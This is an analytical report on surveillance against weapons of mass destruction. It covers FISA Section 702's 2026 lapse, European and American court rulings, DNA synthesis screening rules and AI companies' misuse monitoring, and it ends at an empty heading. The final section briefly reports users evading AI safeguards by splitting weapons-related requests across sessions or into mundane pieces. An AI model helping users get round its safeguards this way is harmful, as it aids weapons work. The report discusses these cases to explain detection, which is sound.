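Jonathan Fischbach thinks four things decide whether the public is comfortable with a monitoring programme: whether more than one branch of government controls it, who holds the data, whether people have consented, and whether the government can use the data to prosecute the people who supplied it. He drew these from the arguments Congress and campaigners had over how American intelligence agencies collect phone records and messages, and he had no survey to show that the wider public thinks the same way.

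| Programme | More than one branch in control | Who holds the data | Consent | Use against the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioWatch | Congress funds and audits it | Government | No | Tests identify nobody |
| Checks of Muslim sites | No court approved them | Government | No | Possible |
| City sewage sampling | Varies | Health agencies and laboratories | No | Very hard if the sample covers many people |
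| Jonathan Fischbach's network | Act of Congress, with outside auditors | Private bodies | Yes, from those who carry detectors | Banned for the carrier only |
| Detector in every phone | Undecided | Undecided | Hard to refuse | Undecided |

The checks of Muslim sites do badly on all four factors, and they caused the most anger. BioWatch also operates without consent and leaves the data with the government, but its critics complain about its cost and performance, hardly ever about privacy. Consent probably matters less when a sensor records nothing about individuals. Privacy complaints may also be rare because few people know the samplers are there.

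The four factors leave out how officials choose whom to check. A judge's approval of the FBI's list of mosques would have answered one of Abdul-Malik's complaints, but Hooper's would have been just as strong. Jonathan Fischbach recognises that minorities have particular reason to fear surveillance, and suggests a presidential order listing activities that agencies may not monitor. A rule that sensors must cover a whole district, unless officials have specific evidence about a particular site, would deal with the problem more directly.

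His protection against prosecution is also limited. The government could not use a report from your own phone against you, but it could use reports from other phones nearby. He acknowledges this limit and explains that without it, a terrorist could gain immunity by joining the network. Under the same rule, the government could use reports from strangers' phones against a thyroid patient on a crowded train, whether or not she had joined.

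A network that relies on volunteers could still be large enough. About 28 per cent of people in England and Wales regularly used the official contact-tracing app during the covid pandemic. The same share of Americans would be roughly 95 million people, well above the level at which Longman and Fischbach expect their method to start working. However, the app was free, ran on phones that people already owned, and offered protection from a widespread disease. To carry a radiation detector, people would have to buy a new phone, and most of them never expect to see the kind of attack it guards against.

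## Interception of communications and what courts require of it

Governments intercept communications because people's messages may reveal a plot before sensors detect any materials. They also collect the messages of people who have done nothing wrong. The best-documented programme of this kind is the American one under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, but the collection continues.

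### How Section 702 works

Under FISA's original 1978 provisions, the government generally has to get a court order for each target by showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Congress added Section 702 in 2008 to remove the need for individual orders when the targets are foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure that replaced those orders.

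Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets out how the agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' data and search what they have collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, either approves the certification for up to a year or orders changes. Analysts then choose the targets without returning to the judges. They must expect a target to yield useful foreign intelligence but need not suspect a crime. The government gives American communications companies the target's email address or phone number and orders them to hand over the messages. If a company refuses, the court can order it to comply and hold it in contempt if it still refuses.

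Suppose a trader in Dubai is buying vacuum pumps for a foreign centrifuge programme and emails a sales clerk in Ohio. The trader is a lawful target and the clerk is not, but the government gets both sides of the correspondence. Officials call this incidental collection. An FBI agent may later search the database for the clerk's email address and read the results without a warrant. The clerk might be an accomplice, or she might have refused the order because it looked suspicious.

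Section 702 falls somewhere between targeted and bulk monitoring. Analysts have a reason for choosing each target, but there were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). No judge approved them individually. Nobody has published a count of the Americans whose messages the agencies collected along with those of the targets.

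### The evidence that it helps against weapons

The programme's legal purpose covers weapons of mass destruction, because FISA's definition of foreign intelligence includes information that helps protect the United States against their international proliferation. In 2023 officials disclosed that one of the three certifications then in force was for counter-proliferation, and the other two covered terrorism and foreign governments.

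Interception seems well suited to this work, because someone buying parts for a secret programme has to correspond with suppliers, shippers and banks. The evidence that it succeeds is mostly secret. In one of its few declassified examples, the government says that Section 702 helped to stop components for weapons of mass destruction from reaching foreign actors, but it names neither the country nor the components. The CIA has said that about 70 per cent of the successful weapons and counter-proliferation disruptions it supported from 2018 to 2022 drew on Section 702. Outsiders can learn little from that percentage without knowing how many disruptions there were, or whether other sources would have been enough.

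The government's preferred statistic is even less informative about weapons. According to the government, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). This figure measures how often analysts use the material on any subject, not what the country would lose without it.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members can read the classified record, reported on the programme in September 2023. According to Lawfare, all five members, from both parties, thought the programme valuable enough that Congress should renew it, but wanted major reforms. Their agreement is better evidence than the percentages, because they had seen the secret cases and some were strong critics of the FBI. But they were judging the programme as a whole, so Congress could accept their judgment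 and still doubt the need for warrantless searches for information about Americans.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The board judged those searches much less favorably. It wrote in its 2023 report that the FBI had "struggled" to show their unique value in criminal investigations, and that improper searches connected with civil unrest "numbered in the tens of thousands" between November 2020 and December 2021. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant rule, has collected these passages. The FBI has admitted improperly searching for people involved in the January 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested in the 2020 racial justice protests, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

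In one case an FBI analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department later found that only eight of the search terms had enough connection with foreign influence to satisfy the rules.

The board split three to two over the remedy. The majority wanted to require a judge's approval before FBI staff could see the results of a search for an American. A House proposal to require warrants failed on a 212-212 vote in April 2024. Congress instead renewed the law for two years with 56 changes, CyberScoop reports, including a requirement that FBI staff get internal approval before searching.

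The FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, more than 57,000 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. The number rose to 7,413 in 2025, which the intelligence director's office described as a slight increase, although it was a rise of about a third. The number of foreign targets grew by about 42 per cent between 2022, when it was 246,073, and 2025, so a shrinking programme did not cause the fall in searches. The lower number of searches weakens one practical objection to a warrant rule, since a court could plausibly manage about 20 a day. A remaining objection is that an agent who wants to know whether the Ohio clerk is being deceived may have no probable cause to suspect her of anything, and without it could not get an ordinary warrant.

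The board can no longer do the work it did in 2023. The Trump administration removed its three Democratic members in 2025 and another seat was already empty, which left only Beth Williams, who had dissented from the majority's warrant proposal. In April 2026 the board's staff issued a report under her that praised Section 702 and warned that agents might now be searching too little and missing threats. The warning could be right, but the report carries less weight than a unanimous one from a full board.

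### How the law lapsed

The two-year renewal was due to end on 20 April 2026. According to PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies*, about 20 Republicans helped block a longer extension in the House that month, and Congress extended the program by only ten days. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal. The Senate would not take it up, so the two chambers agreed on another 45 days (The Washington Times, 2026).

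Before that time ran out, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Pulte had no national security experience. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reports that Democrats also objected that he had pursued some of Trump's political opponents with allegations of mortgage fraud. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a long-standing supporter of Section 702, compared giving Pulte these powers to "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old".

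Two more attempts at renewal failed, and the law expired on 12 June. The April figures below come from New Hampshire Public Radio (2026), the Senate figures from CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026), and the figures for the last vote from Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result | Democrats in favour | Republicans against |
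|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | House: renew for three years | Passed, 235–191 | 42 | 22 |
| 5 June | Senate: move towards a vote on an extension | Failed, 47–52 | 1 | 7 |
| 11 June | House: short extension without changes | Failed, 198–218 | 7 | 19 |

### Distrust or party conflict

Campaigners and journalists disagree about the cause of the lapse. ABC News' *Clayton confirmation as DNI could pave way for extension* (2026) attributes it to senators' concerns about Pulte. The Brennan Center replies that the House leadership had already failed twice before anyone had heard of his appointment. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reform.

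The votes give some support to each account. Between April and June, Republican opposition in the House hardly changed, while Democratic support fell from 42 to seven. If Democratic support had stayed at 42, the June extension would have had a majority of 233 to 183. It would also have had a majority, of 217 to 199, if the 19 Republican opponents had changed sides. In the Senate, motions of this kind normally need 60 votes, and the seven Republicans would have brought the total only to 54. The comparison is rough because the April and June bills were different, but it suggests that the loss of Democratic votes over Pulte was the immediate cause. The leadership had needed those votes because of Republican distrust of warrantless searches.

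Party conflict and distrust are hard to separate here, because the Democrats' stated objection was that they could not trust the people in charge. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, said it was irresponsible to expect Americans to trust Trump, Pulte and the FBI director with their privacy. Some Democrats distrusted particular officials but not the programme. By November, Himes wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met because he expected "a very different 702" afterwards, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). The Republican holdouts' objection was more durable, because they wanted a warrant rule whoever was in office.

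Many members also saw little risk in rejecting the extension because they believed that collection would continue regardless, and the House left for a week's recess after the vote. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how much security members would have risked to protect privacy, and they don't show what the public thought.

### What continued after June

Collection continued because, under the 2008 law, any order in force when the authority expires remains in force until its own end date. The intelligence court had approved a new certification in March 2026, which the Brennan Center calculates allows collection until 17 March 2027. Himes warned that no court had tested this theory. No court has tested the present wording, but the intelligence court upheld a similar clause in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had expired and Yahoo resisted an order issued under it. Congress has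 since strengthened the clause. Companies that receive orders also remain protected from lawsuits, which removes their main reason to refuse.

In November the intelligence director, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law, saying that delay would put American lives at risk. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before the Democrats took control of both chambers, which they had won in the midterm elections. Senator Ron Wyden, a leading critic of the programme, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, reports no decision since.

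If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual order for each target from March 2027. In recent years the court has issued a few hundred of these annually, so the government would have to drop most of the 350,000 targets or watch them in some other way. Two senior Republican senators have suggested that the president might fill the gap by executive order. This could be worse for legitimacy than Section 702, because the government might be watching the same people without a statute or a yearly review by judges.

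### What European courts require

In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights considered a German law that allowed the foreign intelligence service to scan international calls for chosen catchwords to detect a few listed dangers, including illegal trade in arms and sensitive technology. The court found the safeguards adequate and rejected the complaint. Officials needed orders, which lasted no more than three months, and an independent commission could stop the monitoring.

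The court's fullest statement is *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case that campaigners and journalists brought after Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents on American and British surveillance in 2013. The judges accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to find threats it does not yet know about. They did not require prior suspicion of a particular person, since that would defeat the purpose. They divided the process into four stages: collecting the messages, filtering them with search terms, having analysts read some of them, and keeping or sharing the results. The intrusion grows at each stage, so the safeguards must get stronger.

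National law must set out the grounds on which the state may intercept communications in bulk, and when it may intercept an individual's communications. It must also set rules for authorising the operation, selecting and reading messages, passing them to others, and storing and erasing them. Someone independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset. An independent body must supervise it and have the power to correct breaches, and there must be an independent review afterwards.

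Britain's old system failed on three points. A minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts could search for a named person without prior approval inside the agency. By the time of the judgment, Britain had already replaced the system with one in which judicial commissioners also approve warrants. One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought the court was far too lenient and wrote that it had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". His worry has some force, because the judgment treats bulk interception as a normal power and regulates its use. But banning it altogether would leave a state able to watch only the people it already suspected.

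The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter about the storage of communications data, meaning records of who contacted whom, when and from where. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies keep these records on everybody for six months to two years. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allows a government to order general storage only when it faces a serious and genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. To fight serious crime, a government may order storage of records for particular groups or places, and general storage of internet addresses.

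A credible report that a group was preparing a nerve agent attack would probably justify such an order for some months. The general possibility that someone will one day make a dangerous germ probably would not, because that possibility never ends and the court has ruled out permanent, routine storage. This is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's advice to build the capacity before anyone can see the threat.

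The Luxembourg court also examined Section 702 in *Schrems II* (2020). It struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because American law set too few limits on the surveillance of Europeans and gave them no effective way to challenge it. In September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the replacement agreement. It assessed the agreement as things stood in July 2023, when the American oversight board on which the agreement partly relies had all five members.

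### American exceptions to the warrant rule

American judges start from the rule that a search needs a warrant based on probable cause, but they allow exceptions. One exception covers administrative searches, such as routine inspections of chemical plants, which check compliance with regulations. Under the "special needs" exception, officials may not need a warrant or any suspicion if the search is reasonable and its purpose goes beyond ordinary law enforcement. In 1989 the Supreme Court used this exception to allow drug tests of railway staff after accidents.

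The Court enforced the condition about purpose in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), when it struck down roadblocks where police looked for drugs, because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. The majority added that police could almost certainly set up a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. In *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006), a federal appeals court upheld random bag checks on the New York subway. The police looked only for explosives, and passengers could refuse and leave.

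These rulings give the government a good argument for checkpoints that look only for radioactive material or nerve agents. They also provide some legal protection against function creep. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled against a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police, even though the hospital said its aim was to protect health.

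The argument is weaker for interception, because it is secret and nobody can decline it by walking away. Even so, the appeal court for intelligence cases relied on similar reasoning in the 2008 Yahoo case, when it held that the government needs no warrant for foreign intelligence surveillance of foreign powers and their agents abroad. It is still disputed whether the government needs a warrant to search what it has collected for an American's messages. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that a federal appeals court in 2019 and a trial judge in December 2024 gave support to the view that such a search needs a warrant or a recognised exception, while the intelligence court has rejected that view.

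### Searching everyone near a place

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on a different kind of bulk search in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied data on all of these phones, then more detail on fewer of them, and finally three names. One was Okello Chatrie, who pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal.

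Six justices held that the police had conducted a search when they obtained his location data, although it covered only about two hours and he had agreed to share it with Google. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the government had relied on an older doctrine, under which people lose their privacy rights in information they give to a company. The majority replied that people carry smartphones to use the apps, so accepting an app's terms does not give up constitutional protection.

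The Court left open whether a warrant covering everyone near a place can be valid. After a release of nerve agent in a station, investigators would want a list of everyone who had been nearby, and they could probably get it without a warrant while lives were in immediate danger. Doing so months later would be harder to justify. The UNC article suggests that the reasoning may also affect warrants requiring Google to identify everyone who typed certain search terms. In a weapons case, such a warrant could cover everyone who had looked up how to make sarin.

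### What rulings can establish about legitimacy and trust

Secrecy can keep a court from ever ruling on whether a surveillance power is lawful. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not prove that the government had collected their messages. Such proof is nearly impossible to get when the programme is secret. The Strasbourg court often lets people challenge secret surveillance without it, which is why it could examine the British system as a whole.

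Judges who examine a system as a whole still depend on what officials disclose. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Strasbourg court looked at law and practice in 2017 and described Britain's supervision of interception as independent and effective. That year, MI5 knew that it was probably holding data unlawfully and had not told the commissioner. This shows how much a supervisor's effectiveness depends on the agency's honesty, though it does not prove the judges wrong about interception, because the data and the legal powers were partly different.

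Rulings also tend to come after the practice in question has changed. Britain had replaced its system before the Strasbourg court condemned the old one. Google had moved location histories from its servers to users' own phones before *Chatrie*, so a similar warrant served on the company today would produce nothing. Many other apps still collect locations, however.

None of these courts measured public trust. A government that loses in court may lose public confidence because the case exposed wrongdoing, or gain some because judges showed they could restrain it. To find out which, researchers would need to survey people before and after a ruling and ask whether they had heard of it. Nobody seems to have done this for *Big Brother Watch*, *Chatrie* or the cases on data retention. People changed what they searched for and read after Snowden's leaks, but this is a different kind of evidence,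 and it concerns the revelation of surveillance more than any ruling on it.

People also cannot respond to a court opinion they are not allowed to read. The law required the government to release the intelligence court's latest opinion on Section 702 by a date in September 2026. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the government had still not released it almost two weeks after the deadline. In early December, while Congress was deciding whether to restore the law, the order that allows the collection to continue was still secret.

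## Screening DNA orders and their customers

A company that makes DNA to order has to read each sequence to build the molecule, so it can also check, without a warrant, whether the sequence comes from a dangerous organism. Companies have mostly done this voluntarily. In November 2026 the US government made screening a condition of federal research money, and the EU is considering a law that would require it of every seller.

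### Why DNA orders are a checkpoint

A genome stored in a computer cannot infect anyone. Somebody first has to make the DNA, and most laboratories buy it from a supplier. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, therefore treat synthesis as the main point at which someone can intercept misuse. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its relative RNA.)

Concern began in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not vetted him adequately. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol (*Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*,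 The Scientist).

Blocking an order does not close every route to a weapon, and a plotter who got the DNA would still need the kind of laboratory skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news story on the American policy, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but would like more money to go to vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics.

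### What happens to an order

Suppose a small vaccine company orders a gene from a bacterium that the US government lists as dangerous. The supplier's software first compares the sequence with databases of known organisms. Center for Health Security (2025) summarises the American framework of 2024, which the new policy replaces. Under that framework, a sequence was "of concern" if its best match was a listed organism or toxin, unless an identical sequence also occurred in an unlisted one. This exception avoids false alarms like those that harmless relatives of the tularaemia bacterium caused in BioWatch. Suppliers could also exempt sequences known to pose no risk.

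The vaccine company's gene is flagged, so the supplier moves on to customer screening, which means checking who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate need. Staff might confirm that the company exists, look up its scientists' publications and ask what the gene is for. Under the industry protocol, a person assesses flagged sequences, according to The Scientist. Like the second check on airline passengers, this review is useful because the reviewer learns something that was not available to the software. A vaccine developer with a suitable laboratory will normally get its gene, perhaps a few days late.

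If the answers do not make sense, the supplier refuses the order, keeps a record and may report the customer. American guidance has long directed suppliers to the FBI, which has a weapons of mass destruction co-ordinator in each of its field offices.

### Flags, costs and test results

Companies publish little about how many orders they flag or what the reviews cost. A hypothetical supplier that received 2,000 orders a day and flagged 1 per cent of them would have 20 to review. At half an hour each, the reviews would take ten hours a day and require people who know enough biology to judge the customers' answers. Hardly any of the 20 customers would be planning harm.

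*Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent on screening. Any such ratio depends heavily on guesses about how likely a catastrophe is and how often screening would prevent it. The costs are easier to establish, and Franz and colleagues think free screening software has reduced them considerably.

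Tests show that screening can miss dangerous sequences. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 supplied them. Critics replied that the sales were legal, which is a fair defence of the companies but does not show that the rules are adequate. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening programs had missed many of the sequences in a deliberately difficult test. After an update, the programs caught on average 97 per cent of the sequences most likely to be harmful.

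In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on screening. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to check both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They are still optimistic but concede that technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped.

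### The American policy

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, to be approved, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) using a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Approved suppliers also have to check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that these records include suppliers' dealings with customers, and that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

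A laboratory that breaches the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomes the policy but expects it to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers, Wang reports. NIST also has to write standards and test screeners quickly, with no guaranteed funding for that work.

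The reporting rule could affect trust the most. Suppliers must still report concerns they cannot resolve, but according to NTI, screeners will now also report flagged orders directly to the FBI or another federal agency. If those reports go out before anyone has spoken to the customer, the FBI will mostly receive the names of legitimate researchers. NIST has not yet settled the timing and procedures. A rule on how long the FBI may keep the reports, and what else it may use them for, would help prevent function creep.

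A court might also regard government-mandated DNA screening as a government search under the Constitution, even when private companies do the screening. In 1989, the Supreme Court allowed drug tests of railway staff, but it treated tests by private railways as government searches because federal regulations required or encouraged them. The exception for special needs would probably cover DNA screening.

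The policy does not bind laboratories that receive no federal money. These laboratories do an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening to them. The campaign group ARI (2026) says S. 3741 would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

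Unusually, much of the industry wants regulation. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* points out that companies pay for screening but society as a whole benefits. Careful companies are therefore at a disadvantage against careless ones. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, technologists and former White House officials also called for compulsory screening and record-keeping in June. Their support is evidence of agreement among experts, but they are not the customers most likely to have an order refused.

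### European and British rules

Euronews (2026) reported in June that the EU has no law on these purchases. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) would create one. Sellers would have to ask every buyer of a listed product for proof of identity, affiliation and the intended use. They could skip this if they had checked the customer within the past five years and the new order was not unusual. They would have to refuse a suspicious order and report it within 24 hours of judging it suspicious. The same duties would apply to a scientist who gives listed DNA to someone at another institution.

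Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

Britain relies on DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), which is voluntary. The UK government said wider access to synthetic DNA may bring "a small increase" in risk. By August 2026 ministers were considering a law that would make suppliers check customers and report worrying orders to the authorities, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

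| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Policy issued, in full force from October 2027 | Proposed law | Voluntary guidance, law under consideration |
| Who is bound | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Anyone who supplies listed products | Nobody |
| Records | Screening results and dealings with customers, for at least eight years | Transactions, for three years | No legal duty under the guidance |
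| Who receives reports | FBI and other federal authorities | A national contact point linked to the police | No compulsory reports under the guidance |

The European proposal would have sellers report only orders they judged suspicious, so the police should receive fewer innocent people's names than if sellers had to report every flagged order. But sellers would also have to hand over their transaction records whenever the competent authorities asked, and the proposal's article on records does not require a court order.

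### Secrets, refusals and small laboratories

A drug company's DNA orders can reveal what it is working on long before it applies for a patent. Its supplier has to see the sequence, but a separate screening company may see it too, and the longer the sequence is kept, the more time thieves have to steal it. Some systems reduce this risk by encrypting the sequence before the screener checks it.

Suppliers disagree less about sequences than they used to, but a customer refused by one company can still try another. Sharing information about refusals would help prevent this. The European Commission wants sellers to consider "past incidents or refused orders" at other companies where that information is available. But sharing refusals could also spread one company's mistakes. A reviewer might confuse two scientists with similar names, or refuse a newcomer because she has no publications, and the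 next company might treat that refusal as evidence against the customer.

The proposal's articles on screening give a refused customer no right to an explanation or an appeal. She could use European data protection law to ask what information a seller holds about her, though exceptions for police work might limit the answer. An independent body that could review refusals within a few days and correct the shared record would make the system much fairer with little loss of security. The body would not have to tell the customer which detail had raised suspicion.

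Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave a plotter unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This secrecy is sensible, but it creates a similar problem for public scrutiny by making it harder for outsiders to check whether companies are doing what they promise. Confidential testing by NIST is a reasonable compromise if NIST publishes the overall results.

Established institutions can supply the paperwork most easily. Under the European proposal, publications, a track record and suitable facilities count in a customer's favour, and a new laboratory in a poor country may have few of these. Its local supplier may struggle too. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide had publicly identifiable screening. In many poorer countries,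 they attribute this to governments not having considered the issue yet, rather than to opposition.

American rules will affect many of these suppliers anyway. The United States buys 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think that rules for access to its market could cover roughly half of global orders. Foreign companies would then follow rules that voters in their own countries had no say in. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that regulation may favour large companies, which can afford compliance staff.

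### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA, so no supplier sees the order. The new American policy requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The European proposal would also require a screening mechanism in each machine, and would forbid storing the list of dangerous sequences on the machine in a form that users could extract.

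This moves the monitoring from the supplier to the scientist's own laboratory. A supplier learns only what a customer buys from it, whereas a machine that needs approval to make DNA could give the screener a record of everything a laboratory makes. Scientists who accept checks on their purchases may object to that, particularly if the machine stops working when the internet connection fails. Wang notes that the American policy covers new machines and encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to take back old ones.

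### The prosecution of Steve Kurtz

Amateur biologists are the customers most likely to look suspicious on paper. The warning signs in the European proposal include having no link to life science research and asking for delivery to a home address. But in a 2013 survey by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, only 8 per cent of amateur biologists worked exclusively at home. Most used shared spaces such as community laboratories, which can vouch for their members. The American authorities have tried two very different ways of dealing with amateur biologists.

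Steve Kurtz taught art at the University at Buffalo and made exhibitions about biotechnology. In May 2004 his wife died of heart failure in her sleep, and he called the emergency services. The police who came noticed laboratory equipment and bacterial cultures. Federal agents detained him, and a team in protective suits searched the house. The bacteria were types that schools and laboratories commonly used and considered harmless.

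A grand jury investigated Kurtz for biological weapons offences but indicted him only for mail and wire fraud, along with Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh. Ferrell had ordered $256 worth of bacteria through his university and passed them to Kurtz. Prosecutors said this had deceived the supplier. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2007. A judge threw out the case against Kurtz in April 2008, ruling that the indictment did not describe a crime even if everything in it was true.

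The first suspicion was understandable less than three years after the anthrax letters, and the police could not have known at a glance that the cultures were harmless. Four years of prosecution after laboratory tests had shown they were harmless is much harder to defend. The government began by looking for a weapon and ended up pursuing a dispute over paperwork, which is a small example of function creep.

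Artists and scientists protested and raised money for Kurtz's defence, and amateur biologists continued to cite the case as a reason to be wary of the authorities. Because Kurtz's troubles began when he called for help, the case also gave them a reason to be less willing to report anything, though nobody seems to have measured whether it had that effect.

### The FBI's outreach to community laboratories

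From about 2009 the FBI tried to befriend amateur biologists. Edward You, an agent in its Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate, went to their meetings and encouraged them to get to know the co-ordinator in their local field office. In June 2012 the FBI paid for amateurs from the United States and abroad to attend a conference in Walnut Creek, California. The FBI wanted them to report anything worrying and to know whom to call. Local agents who had visited a community laboratory would also be less likely to mistake an ordinary experiment for a weapon.

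The journalist Howard Wolinsky reported in *EMBO Reports* in 2016 that the FBI had won over a fair number of American amateurs, but that Europeans remained sceptical of its intentions. Some of that scepticism seems reasonable, because an agent who offers advice is also gathering information, and a laboratory that depends on the FBI's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a request for its members' names.

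The outreach was probably better for trust than the prosecution, but the evidence consists of interviews and participants' impressions. The FBI does not seem to have published how many tips came from community laboratories, or whether any concerned a real threat. The amateurs who met its agents had also chosen to do so, and those most frightened by the Kurtz case probably stayed away.

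## How AI companies watch for weapons work and when they call the police

An AI company may see a whole project, from the first idea to the grant application, while a DNA supplier sees only what a customer orders. The large AI companies scan users' messages for signs of weapons work, and their staff decide whose account to close and when to tell the authorities. Most of the public evidence comes from two American companies, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), and nearly all of it is their own account of what they did.

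### From a flagged message to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Software analyses what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and matching of files against known ones. If the software flags something, trained staff read the message with the rest of the conversation and review the account's activity over time. They may dismiss the flag, close the account or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI also tries to find and close the same person's other accounts.

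Staff need to look at the whole account because a careful user may never send an incriminating message. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, gives two examples that don't involve weapons of mass destruction. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and split the work across many sessions so that no single one showed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. A procurement manager in Moscow asked for supplier searches and draft emails that were individually mundane but together were an attempt to get dual-use goods past European export controls. A company has to examine a lot of business correspondence, most of it from honest buyers, to catch someone like him.

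Anthropic has a team that investigates such cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team gets leads from the company's own software, outside partners and public sources. The investigators work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who it was. They then close the accounts, use their findings to improve the classifiers, and sometimes share the findings with governments. In several of the 2026 cases, they also alerted rival AI companies whose models the same people were using. Information about a user can therefore reach a government or a competitor without a court's approval.

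Bulk interception goes through stages similar to those of AI companies' monitoring. The European Court of Human Rights requires independent bodies to authorise and supervise bulk interception, but its ruling was about states, and an AI company usually authorises and supervises its own monitoring.

### The nuclear classifier

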